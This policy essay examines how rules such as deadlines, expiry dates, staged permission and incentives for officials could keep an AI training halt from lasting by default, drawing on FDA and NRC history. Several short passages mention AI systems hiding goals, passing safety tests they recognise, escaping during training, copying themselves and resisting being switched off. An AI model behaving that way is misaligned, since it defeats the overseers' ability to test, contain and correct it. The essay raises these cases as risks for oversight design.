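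So an outsider who knows only that a halt has lasted 15 years can infer very little about why the regulators kept it. They may fear the blame for lifting it, but they may also care about future generations or believe, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that the risk is close to 100%. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait under Bostrom's formula is nearly 16 years.

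Outsiders can detect blame asymmetry once the body has said whose interests it counts, how it weighs them, how large it thinks the risk is and how fast it expects that risk to fall. A body that claims to serve only the living, accepts Bostrom's basic assumptions, puts the risk at 10% and still refuses to lift the halt is stricter than its own standard allows. It could be acting from fear of blame or from a concern for future generations that it hasn't admitted. The body also has to state its values before it decides, because an official who can choose hers afterwards can always explain a decision made out of fear as concern for the unborn.

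## Which decision rules could stop a halt from lasting by default?

A resumption body can state its values clearly and still put off applying them. The result then depends on the default outcome, which is whether the halt continues or lapses if the body makes no decision. Legislators can stop a ban from lasting only because nobody ended it. They can set a deadline for each decision, make the ban expire unless it is renewed, specify in advance what would end it, allow the activity back in stages, or fix how much weight officials give to each kind of mistake. The best evidence on these rules comes from deadlines for drug reviews.

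### The FDA's review clock

Before 1992 the FDA faced no penalty for a slow review. Under that year's user-fee law, the agency undertook to finish nine out of ten reviews of new drugs within a set time after the company applied. The limit was six months for drugs that looked like a real advance and twelve months for the rest (ten after 1997). *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) says the staff took these deadlines seriously because an agency that ran late risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its reviewers. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008), though some of that came from hiring more people.

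The agency can meet the clock's deadline by refusing the drug, and missing the deadline does not put the drug on sale. In the threshold model, such a deadline removes the option of waiting but doesn't change a and b (the shares of the harm and the benefit that the official feels). In the earlier example of an activity with a 5% chance of being dangerous, waiting for a decisive study was worth 0.76 to society, permitting at once was worth 0.45, and refusing was worth nothing. If the deadline falls before the study is finished, society loses 0.31 when the official permits and 0.76 when she refuses. An official who feels only a tenth of the benefit will refuse. So such a deadline mainly helps against officials who are stalling without learning anything.

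The model predicts a batch of refusals just before each deadline. Carpenter and colleagues could not test this, because the FDA does not consistently release data on the drugs it turns down, but they found that approvals bunched before deadlines. Among 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and twelve times as likely as in its eighth. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth once it was ten. Neither pattern existed before the law, so the deadlines almost certainly caused them.

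### Did hurried approvals do harm?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline more often had serious safety problems later than drugs approved at all other times, both earlier and later. They counted a problem as serious if the FDA added a "black box", its most prominent warning, or if the drug left the market.

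The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. Carpenter then admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had itself "missed a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008). The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or about 13 drugs and 11, so four or five missing warnings could matter a great deal.

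The agency also objected that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The figure was only 28% in Carpenter's corrected count, so the two sides presumably classified the drugs differently.

The 2012 study repeated the analysis on 337 drugs approved after the law took effect, controlling for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very rough, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32. Drugs that reach the deadline may also be harder cases to begin with, in ways these controls miss.

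Other researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found no link between review timing and later safety problems among 219 drugs in an internal FDA database. RAPS notes that Schick, Miller and their colleagues were all FDA officials, and one of them, Clark Nardinelli, had written a letter in the 2008 dispute. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that a JAMA study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, published the same year, found more safety problems after approvals near the deadline. The studies cover some of the same drugs, so their results are not independent. The effect is probably real, but it involves few drugs. If the 88 drugs in the corrected count had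 developed problems at the lower rate, about nine fewer would have had them over thirteen years. But patients also got several hundred drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues themselves say the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

Haste may do the most damage at the end of a drug review, when FDA staff consult outside advisers and settle the warnings and doses on the label. Staff complained of this rush in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. A body deciding whether to lift a halt on AI training would probably also leave the conditions of a restart, such as monitoring and limits on use, until last.

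Drug regulators hurry even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia issue 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for the other months. The American financial year ends in September, so year-end budgets don't explain the December surge there. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials like to finish pending work before the calendar year ends. Drugs approved in these surges have more reported side effects, including deaths.

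Cohen and colleagues' explanation of why hurried officials say yes is the reverse of the usual complaint about the FDA, because the public can count approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear. In the threshold formula, a busy December raises b and lowers a. They estimate that the haste causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they cannot observe how many lives the same drugs save. If regulators are normally too strict, they point out, haste may bring them closer to the right standard. It would still be an odd remedy, since it favours whichever drugs are awaiting a decision in December. They suggest, among other things, a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a rush get another review before the approval becomes final.

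Both features would suit a resumption body. The rules could require it to give a reasoned answer by its deadline, and accept "not yet" only if it names the study it is waiting for and the date it expects the result. Any permission issued close to the deadline could take effect some weeks later, to allow time for a second review.

### When silence means yes

American merger law goes further than the FDA's clock, because a company may proceed if the authorities do nothing. Under a 1976 law, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, in which case it ends 30 days after the companies supply them. After that, the government has to go to court to stop the merger.

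Approval by default works for mergers because most of them are harmless. The agencies demand more documents in only about 2% of cases, and nearly all the other deals can go ahead once the waiting period ends without objection. The rule works less well when the agencies have more deals to review. Companies reported about 3,500 deals in the 2021 financial year, more than double the year before. That August the FTC began sending letters to companies whose waiting period was running out, warning them that its investigation was still open and that they would merge at their own risk. In difficult cases the agencies also persuade companies to sign agreements not to close before a later date, so a review can run past the legal deadline.

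The government can challenge a merger after it has gone through, but that is a weak safeguard. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in December 2020 to undo the purchase. In November 2025 a judge ruled for the company, partly because its market had changed so much since the purchase.

The FDA had a similar default before 1962, when a company could sell a new drug sixty days after applying unless the agency acted. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring its application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. If she had been ill or less persistent, American pharmacies would have sold it.

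A regulator's failure to respond should count as approval only if the average unexamined proposal is already safe enough to permit. Mergers seem to pass that test, but new drugs do not, because most fail in trials. For AI training, the answer depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the other 99 are safe, so the average risk is 0.1%. If a successful system is worth 1 and extinction is 10,000 times as bad as that is good (H = 10,000), each proposal that an overworked office lets through unexamined is worth 0.999 − 10, or about −9, on average. If the worst outcome were an ordinary accident, with H = 10, each would be worth about +0.99.

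The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite default, since its prohibition stays in place until scientists and the public agree to lift it. This guards against a catastrophe caused by resuming training without review, but it doesn't address the critics' original worry, because the ban continues if officials do nothing. Anyone who can stop the body from acting can also prolong the halt. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from American civil servants, could issue no final rulings from January 2017 to March 2022 because it had too few members. If appeals had been granted automatically when the board failed to rule, every appellant would have won. A government could therefore leave seats empty to restart AI training if the law ended the halt by default, or to keep training from ever resuming if the law continued the halt by default.

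### Halts that expire unless renewed

An expiry date applies the same idea to the whole ban rather than to each application. It could change the official's threshold because people tend to blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. If the halt ends by itself, any harm that follows results partly from her omission, so a falls. If she renews the halt, she has acted to withhold the benefit, so b rises. Suppose a drops from 1 to 0.5 and b doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. With a possible harm ten times the benefit, her threshold rises from 1% to 3.8%, still well short of society's 9.1%.

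The shift happens only if somebody notices the renewal. Few people notice the clause on edited embryos in the annual budget. Congress also used the yearly budget to ban new oil leases off parts of the American coast, starting in 1981, and it renewed and widened that ban for 27 years. It let the ban expire in September 2008, a few months after petrol passed four dollars a gallon. New drilling could have lowered prices very little that year, but every driver could see the price, and members of Congress could now be blamed for renewing the ban.

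A rule with an expiry date can still become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In both cases the people who had to renew the rule had come to depend on it.

When the parties are rivals, the greater danger is that they fail to renew the halt for reasons unrelated to the risks of training. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons could be extended only once, for up to five years, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. An AI halt that the United States and China had to renew every few years could end because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, even if training were still just as dangerous.

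A legislature could set different defaults for different training runs. Where a mistake is survivable, as with small or closely watched runs, restrictions could expire unless the body renews them in a separate vote with published reasons. The ban on the largest runs, where a mistake may not be survivable, could stay until the body lifts it.

### Exit conditions written in advance

When the conditions for lifting a ban are written down, an official who lifts it because they are met can point to the list if things go wrong, and one who keeps it anyway has to explain why. So a falls and b rises, as with an expiry date, but only when the evidence supports lifting. The grounding of the 737 MAX until Boeing had repaired seven known faults worked roughly this way.

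Much depends on whether meeting the condition for lifting a halt obliges anyone to act. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment reached 7% in early 2014, but by then the Bank had replaced the condition with vaguer guidance, and it did not raise rates until November 2017. With little inflation, it may well have been right to wait. The Bank had said from the start that it would consider a rise at 7% but did not promise one, so the condition never set an end date for low rates.

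The published proposals for an AI halt, including the Statement on Superintelligence, mostly have conditions of this weaker kind. The most detailed draft treaty came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The halt would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks". That is more a purpose than a test, and two governments could disagree for decades about whether it had been met. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a prohibition of at least twenty years but sets no end date.

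Proposals for testing or licensing offer a different way out, because companies can free one system at a time from the restrictions by passing. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. The programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so inaction would remove the oversight along with any excess caution.

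Supporters of a long halt have a serious reason to keep the conditions for lifting it vague. Nobody knows what would show that a superintelligence was safe, so a precise condition written too early could be wrong, and companies would train their systems to meet it. A more modest condition could instead test the tools for checking AI systems. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which lacked access to the model's internals and training data, failed. A treaty could require outside auditors to find such planted goals in, say, 95% of trials before the training limit rises. Auditors who passed might still miss a goal that arose by itself and was better hidden, so passing would justify a small increase in the limit rather than the end of the halt.

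It also takes many tests to show that a danger is rare. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 such trials, and showing that it is below the 0.01% threshold in the extinction example takes 30,000. The trials would also need to resemble real use, and a model that recognised them as tests could pass all 30,000 and still be dangerous.

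### Permission in stages

A staged restart would make the body more willing to approve a limited trial if it could stop the trial early. Making the trial smaller doesn't by itself change the threshold. If a trial carries a tenth of the harm and brings a tenth of the benefit, their ratio is the same, and a fearful official still refuses when the chance of harm is above 1%. Suppose instead that monitoring would let her withdraw permission after a tenth of the harm had occurred, while a safe activity would go on to deliver its full benefit. With H reduced to 1, her threshold rises to 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, which was society's threshold without monitoring. Society's own threshold would now be 50%, so she would still be too strict, but she would say yes far more often. This assumes that she expects to be blamed only for the harm that happens. If, as in Carpenter's model, people treat any withdrawal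 as proof that she was wrong, being able to withdraw permission will reassure her much less.

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which approves drugs before their benefit is proven, is the best test of staged permission. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that entered the programme between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had given 33 full approval for their original use, 11 had lost or given up their accelerated approval for that use, and 8 were still unresolved.

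Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or better. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff found in 2024 that, of 46 cancer uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 29 had gained full approval but only 20 had shown such a benefit in a later trial. The trials are also often late, and a company has less reason to hurry once its drug is on sale. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of them past their planned completion date. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Novel Drugs in 2020* also raises doubts about whether the agency can make companies finish such studies on time.

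Monitoring did find problems. Mooghali and colleagues report that 36 of the 52 drugs later needed safety action, usually a new warning. The first action came after a median of 2.2 years. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Problems were found more often where the required follow-up studies included a safety analysis (12 of 13 drugs, compared with 24 of 39 without one), which suggests that regulators find more problems when they require one. The study has no comparison group of ordinary approvals, so it can't show that early permission caused the problems.

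The programme has been weakest at withdrawing approval. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company fought the proposal until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. A staged system can be this slow to withdraw a permission even when everybody agreed in advance that the permission was provisional. In December 2022 Congress responded to such delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. A resumption body could likewise require that monitors with the power to stop a run be in place before each stage begins.

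AI training would need some sorting, since developers can undo some steps far more easily than others.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Letting customers use a model that runs on its maker's computers | Usually, within hours | Harm already done, and rival models trained on its answers |
| Raising the computing limit for one supervised run | Partly. The developer can stop the run and delete the model | What the engineers learned, which may make the next run cheaper |
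| Giving a model in training access to the internet | Only if it has not escaped or copied itself | Anything it changed or left elsewhere |
| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it | No | Every copy |
| Training a superintelligence | Not if it can resist being switched off | Perhaps no second attempt |

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was the easiest kind of reversal. OpenAI's escape that September belongs in the third row, because it happened during training, before there was a product to recall. A drug in an early trial can hurt only the people who take it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do its worst damage at the stage meant to test it. Containment therefore matters more in the early stages than keeping them small.

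Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the second row, because nobody can withdraw what engineers learn about building dangerous systems more efficiently. If they are right, a series of small steps would permanently reduce safety, even if the body could delete every model. If Bostrom is right that safety researchers learn much more from real systems than from guesswork, refusing the early steps would leave the body with little to learn from. Whether stages are a compromise or a mistake depends more on this disagreement than on any view about officials' courage.

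### Publishing the weights

A legislature could also tell the body how many times worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful delay. A published ratio of 10 to 1 gives a threshold of 9.1%, so an official who refuses approval has to claim that the probability of harm is above 9.1%. If she follows the rule honestly, a and b become equal, whatever she fears. The ratio could differ between kinds of danger, as the best significance threshold did between diseases in Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations.

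England has something close to this for medicines. For about two decades the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to buy, generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Anyone could check a refusal against this published range. Patients and newspapers still attacked the refusals, and in 2011 the government set up a separate fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. Politicians could still override the range, but people could see when they did and roughly by how much.

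A frightened official can get around a published ratio more easily by raising her estimate of the danger. If the threshold is 9.1% and her honest estimate is 5%, she need only report 10%. Outsiders can check such estimates for ordinary accidents by comparing a series of them with what later happened, but they can't do this for extinction. With a threshold near 0.01%, the decision may also depend on whether the risk is 0.005% or 0.02%, a difference that no known test could measure. A published ratio would therefore constrain the body most in the early, limited stages of a restart and hardly at all in a decision about superintelligence.

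## Which incentives for the members and their institution could correct the bias?

Even with a published ratio for weighing a halt lifted too early against one kept too long, a member of a resumption body who fears blame can still get the answer she wants by overstating the danger. Legislators could instead change the consequences she fears, or give part of the decision to someone else.

Under the threshold formula, she becomes less strict if b, the share of the lost benefit that she feels, rises or if a, the share of the harm that she feels, falls. These two changes can have the same effect for an ordinary accident, but they differ for extinction, because she would then mostly feel the loss of her own life and family, which no legal protection reduces. The table uses the earlier figures of 1 for the benefit, 10 for the harm from an accident, 10,000 for the harm from extinction, and 20 for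 the most harm she can feel.

| | Threshold for an ordinary accident | Threshold for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The official as she is (a = 1, b = 0.1) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| She feels more of the cost of delay (b = 0.5) | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| She feels less blame for approvals (a = 0.2) | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Society | 9.1% | 0.01% |

The member was already too lenient about extinction, and increasing the penalty for delay makes her about five times more lenient. Reducing the blame for approvals doesn't change her leniency. Pressure against delay is therefore much better suited to contained training runs, where the worst outcome is an ordinary accident, than to a decision about superintelligence.

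### Making delay costly

The simplest measure is to require the body to publish a yearly estimate of the halt's costs. American law already requires the White House budget office to report to Congress each year on the costs and benefits of federal rules. That report covers major rules agencies have issued, so it leaves out drugs the FDA never approved.

An estimate of the harm done by an AI halt would depend almost entirely on the share of deaths that the missing AI systems are assumed to prevent. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If the systems would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the halt leads to 620,000 additional deaths a year, and if they would have prevented half, it leads to 31 million. AI companies would pay well for research that supported a high percentage. An estimate confined to the next small step in capability would be easier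 to check, because customers' experience with existing models gives some idea of what a slightly better one would be worth. The same office should also have to estimate the harm that the halt prevents.

Only indirect evidence suggests that such figures would change decisions. For example, Carpenter found that media attention to a disease was associated with faster FDA reviews.

Legislators could also set up an office whose job is to argue for resumption. Since 1976, the US Small Business Administration has had an Office of Advocacy that presses other agencies to consider what their rules cost small firms. AI companies can lobby for themselves, so an advocate for resumption would be more useful if it spoke for people without lobbyists, such as patients with obscure diseases.

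The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a reason in 1999 for having two advocates rather than one impartial investigator. An investigator who is rewarded for changing the decision earns nothing if she finds good evidence on both sides, because the findings cancel out. Two advocates who each argue one side don't have this problem. A resumption advocate would therefore need an opponent with the same budget and access to test results. The opponent's role would be roughly that of the commissioner who has spoken for future generations in Wales since 2016.

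The body may do better to appoint members who really disagree with the others than to assign someone to play devil's advocate. In experiments reported in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally with a real dissenter than with an assigned one. The Catholic Church once had an official, called the devil's advocate, who argued against each proposed saint. John Paul II cut back the office in 1983 and went on to canonise 482 people, far more than any earlier pope. But he also wanted more saints, which may explain both the reform and the increase.

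A third way to discourage delay is to review the body's refusals as well as its approvals. This is hard because nobody sees what a refused activity would have done. Researchers who study bail have the same difficulty, since a defendant held in jail has no chance to miss his trial. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who were assigned similar cases more or less at random. A single worldwide body would have no lenient counterpart to compare it with, and it would make too few decisions for such statistics.

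Auditors could still examine the timing of each approval by asking when the evidence that persuaded the body first became available. The insulin reviewers had compelling data after four months, so any further wait would have counted against whoever caused it. For refusals that still stand, auditors need the body's reasons. The FDA took a step in this direction in 2025, when it began publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it has not approved their drugs. To discourage premature approvals, auditors should also record those made before the evidence was available, including any that happened to turn out well.

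### Making a reasonable approval safer for the official

Legal immunity and job security may not free officials from the fear of blame, because neither spares them congressional hearings or bad press. FDA drug reviewers have both protections, according to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*. In it, Klein and Tabarrok quote Henry Miller, who wrote that lifetime tenure was supposed to free civil servants to consider only the public interest, but "instead, it has given us the worst of both worlds". His evidence is anecdotal, though it fits the fact that most reviewers never had much to fear from the courts.

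Legal protection should do more where officials do face personal liability. Italians call this problem "fear of signing". In July 2020 the government temporarily limited officials' liability for financial losses to the state. An official who caused a loss by acting would have to pay only if she had meant to cause it, while one who caused a loss by failing to act remained liable for gross negligence. The change was almost literally an attempt to lower a while keeping b up. It is hard to tell how well it worked, because the pandemic and then a large sum of European recovery money also changed what officials were doing.

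A similar law for a resumption body would have to exclude members with a stake in the outcome, such as shares in an AI company or the promise of a job at one. Otherwise it would give members whom companies had won over the same protection as conscientious ones.

Long, non-renewable terms are a more balanced protection, since they shield members from legislators, companies and governments alike. The electricity regulators Leaver studied were more willing to open price reviews when they had longer terms. She also recommends appointing fewer mid-career professionals, because they care most about what peers and future employers think. That advice is hard to follow in AI, where most of the people who understand the largest training runs are in mid-career and expect to return to a handful of companies and institutes. A body could recruit people near retirement, though they would know less about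 the newest systems.

Another problem for an international body is that its members come from countries with their own interests. In a 2008 study of the European Court of Human Rights, Erik Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. The court has since replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. Judges are a reasonable comparison because they too decide cases that powerful states care about, but a government would probably press harder over AI than over a human rights complaint.

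Tenure also protects members only if nobody can dismiss them. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before his term ended.

The last protection concerns inquiries after something has gone wrong. People, including experts, judge a decision more harshly when it ended badly. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which patients had been injured, but changed the outcome in some copies. The share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was described as permanent instead of temporary.

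If outside experts routinely judged each decision within a few months, before anyone knew how it would turn out, a later inquiry could use their assessment. The inquiry's own members could hardly avoid knowing that a disaster had followed. The early reviews would also catch careless approvals that had not yet done any harm, so they would work against both failures.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 led to roughly the right kind of inquiry. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a form of paralysis. Miller treats the episode as a classic wrongful approval. The head of the CDC, David Sencer, lost his job. A new health secretary then asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out how officials had reached the decision. They criticised officials for treating making the vaccine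 and using it as one decision, and for failing to settle in advance what would make them reconsider, not just for the epidemic's failure to arrive. Their report appeared in 1978, too late to protect Sencer.

### A second body with a different bias

In January 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a stricter limit on ozone. In September 2011 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, blocked it. President Obama had chosen both the head of the EPA, a self-described environmentalist, and the head of OIRA, an advocate of cost-benefit analysis. Bubb and Warren (2012), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, explain why a president might set up such a conflict deliberately.

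In their model an agency looks for things worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant, and looking takes effort. If it finds one, someone has to decide how strict the rule should be. A rule of strictness s brings a benefit of B × s and costs s²/2. Officials differ in k, the weight they put on the benefit, so an official's satisfaction is proportional to

kBs − s²/2.

He would choose a strictness of k × B, and he searches harder the more satisfaction he expects from finding something.

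Let B be 1, and suppose the president's own weight is also 1. An official who agrees with her would set the strictness at 1 and get a satisfaction of 0.5. A zealot with a weight of 2 would get 2, so he searches much harder. But he would set the strictness at 2, and such a rule is worth nothing to the president. The solution is to let the zealot search and have someone else set the strictness. If a reviewer who shares the president's views sets it at 1, the zealot still gets 1.5, three times what the moderate official would get. He keeps searching hard, and the rule comes out as the president wanted. (The best reviewer actually leans slightly towards the zealot, because that encourages him to search even harder.)

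Bubb and Warren also suggest that a president who mainly wants to relax old rules may do best with an agency keener on relaxing them than she is, again with a more moderate reviewer. Lifting a halt is a task of this kind, since somebody has to invent containment methods, limited runs and tests that would make a restart safe enough. On this reasoning, the advocate for resumption should employ people who badly want training to resume and pay them to find a safe way to do it, and a more cautious body would then decide whether to lift the halt.

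The weakness of the arrangement is that the enthusiasts know more than the reviewer and may hide what they know. Suppose a pollutant is equally likely to be harmful or twice as harmful, and the zealot learns that it is the milder kind. If he keeps quiet, the reviewer assumes average harm and sets a stricter rule. In the model, he tells the truth only if his weight is no more than 1.25 times the reviewer's. If the worse kind were five times as harmful, he would tell the truth at up to twice the reviewer's weight, because hiding it would produce a rule too strict even for him. By the same logic, an enthusiast for AI would probably report a test that pointed to near-certain catastrophe but might suppress one that was merely worrying. The body could require researchers to register every test before they run it, and have the raw results sent to both offices.

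A second reviewer also can't correct delay if it sees only approvals. OIRA mostly reviews the actions agencies take, not their inaction. Bubb and Warren think this is sensible, since the central staff cannot investigate everything an agency has left alone. For a halt it would be a serious gap, because the mistake that worries the critics is inaction. OIRA has occasionally prompted agencies to act. In 2001 it wrote to the FDA urging it to finish a rule requiring food companies to list trans fats on their labels, and the FDA did so in 2003. The reviewer of a resumption body would need a similar right to demand a decision.

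Bubb and Warren offer historical illustrations but do not test their theory against rival explanations. They also acknowledge that, under their theory, if each president appoints zealots for her own side, regulation swings further every time power changes hands. For an international halt, governments would have to agree on who picks the enthusiasts and who picks the reviewer, and a coalition that wanted AI quickly could fill both offices with enthusiasts.

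### Somebody else's approval

Regulators can also save time by relying on one another. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster review of drugs already approved by the FDA, the European Union or one of five other trusted authorities. American and European regulators agreed on more than 90% of applications in a comparison of their decisions from 2014 to 2016. Relying on another regulator's decision would therefore rarely change whether a drug is approved, but patients would get some drugs sooner.

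The danger is that the least careful regulator sets the standard for everyone. Canada allowed thalidomide on sale in 1961, while Frances Kelsey was still asking questions. If the United States had automatically accepted Canadian approvals, her questions would not have kept the drug off the American market. The risk grows with the number of regulators. If five regulators judge a dangerous product independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, and any one approval counts everywhere, the chance of a wrongful approval is 23%. Requiring all five to agree would instead keep out many safe products. If each would approve a safe product 70% of the time, all five would approve it only 17% of the time.

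Under a single global halt, there is no other regulator whose approvals the body could recognise. If several national halts replaced it, automatic recognition of other regulators' approvals would be reckless for the most dangerous systems, because a mistake in one country could harm every country.

A resumption body could accept test results from national AI safety institutes without accepting their conclusions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach. In October 2026 it issued a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports. The commission still reviews each commercial reactor itself. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that some of the data could be classified and that the departments accept different risks than a civilian regulator would.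 The commission added a clause affirming that its safety standards had not changed.

### Forecasts made by other people

A frightened official can't inflate the estimate of danger if someone else supplies it. Members would decide how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful delay, forecasters would estimate the probability of harm, and the formula would determine whether to permit the activity. If members set the ratio at 10 to 1 and forecasters put the probability of harm at 5%, the body would have to permit the activity or explain publicly why it disagreed with the forecast.

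A prediction market can collect forecasts by having people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price indicates how likely traders think the event is. Such markets have done fairly well on some scientific questions. Across four projects that retested 103 published social science findings, they correctly predicted whether a finding would hold up about 73% of the time. Those questions were answered within months, and nobody stood to gain much from a wrong price.

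Prediction markets cannot measure extinction risk, because a trader who correctly bets that AI will kill everyone cannot collect. Nobody has a financial reason to buy that contract, so its price would stay near zero however great the danger. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could also afford to lose money pushing prices in the direction they wanted.

Asking skilled forecasters directly avoids the payment problem, but forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both figures are well above the threshold of about 0.01% in the extinction example, but the choice of group could matter a good deal under a laxer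 standard.

The same tournament gives a reason for caution about the forecasters' record on AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

Forecasts that depend on a decision can also mislead. If everyone expects the body to lift the halt only after excellent test results, forecasters will rightly say that a restart would probably be safe. That forecast applies only to a restart that follows such results, so the body cannot use it to justify restarting without them. The most useful questions would be narrow and answerable soon, such as whether a model will escape from a particular test environment within six months.

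### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2024

The United States has recently tried several of these remedies together on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Critics have long called the NRC too cautious, in much the same terms as critics of the FDA. In its old mission statement, the NRC promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" and did not mention the benefits of nuclear power (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

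The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, gave the commission a year to change that. The new statement had to specify that the NRC would license and regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Axios (2024) called this perhaps the bill's biggest and most controversial change. Congress kept the duty of adequate protection, as the passage of the Act quoted by Devanney shows. In January 2025 the commission adopted new wording, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

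In terms of the threshold formula, the Act makes lost benefits an official part of the decision. A reviewer can cite the mission when approving a reactor, and has to show that the limit was necessary when refusing one. The Act also required the commission to give its staff guidance on carrying out the mission, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that Congress was about to "erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight" by making the regulator look after the industry's finances too, and he compared the result to lax regulation by the FAA.

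President Trump went much further in May 2025. In his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the NRC of guarding Americans against very unlikely dangers while paying too little attention to how such caution harms the country at home and abroad. He told it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power whenever it licensed a reactor. He also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, enforced by limits on the NRC's fees. The order cut staff, reduced the role of the commission's independent safety advisers, and required the NRC to review its radiation limits and rewrite its regulations by November 2026. These changes were meant to support a national target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, four times the 2024 level.

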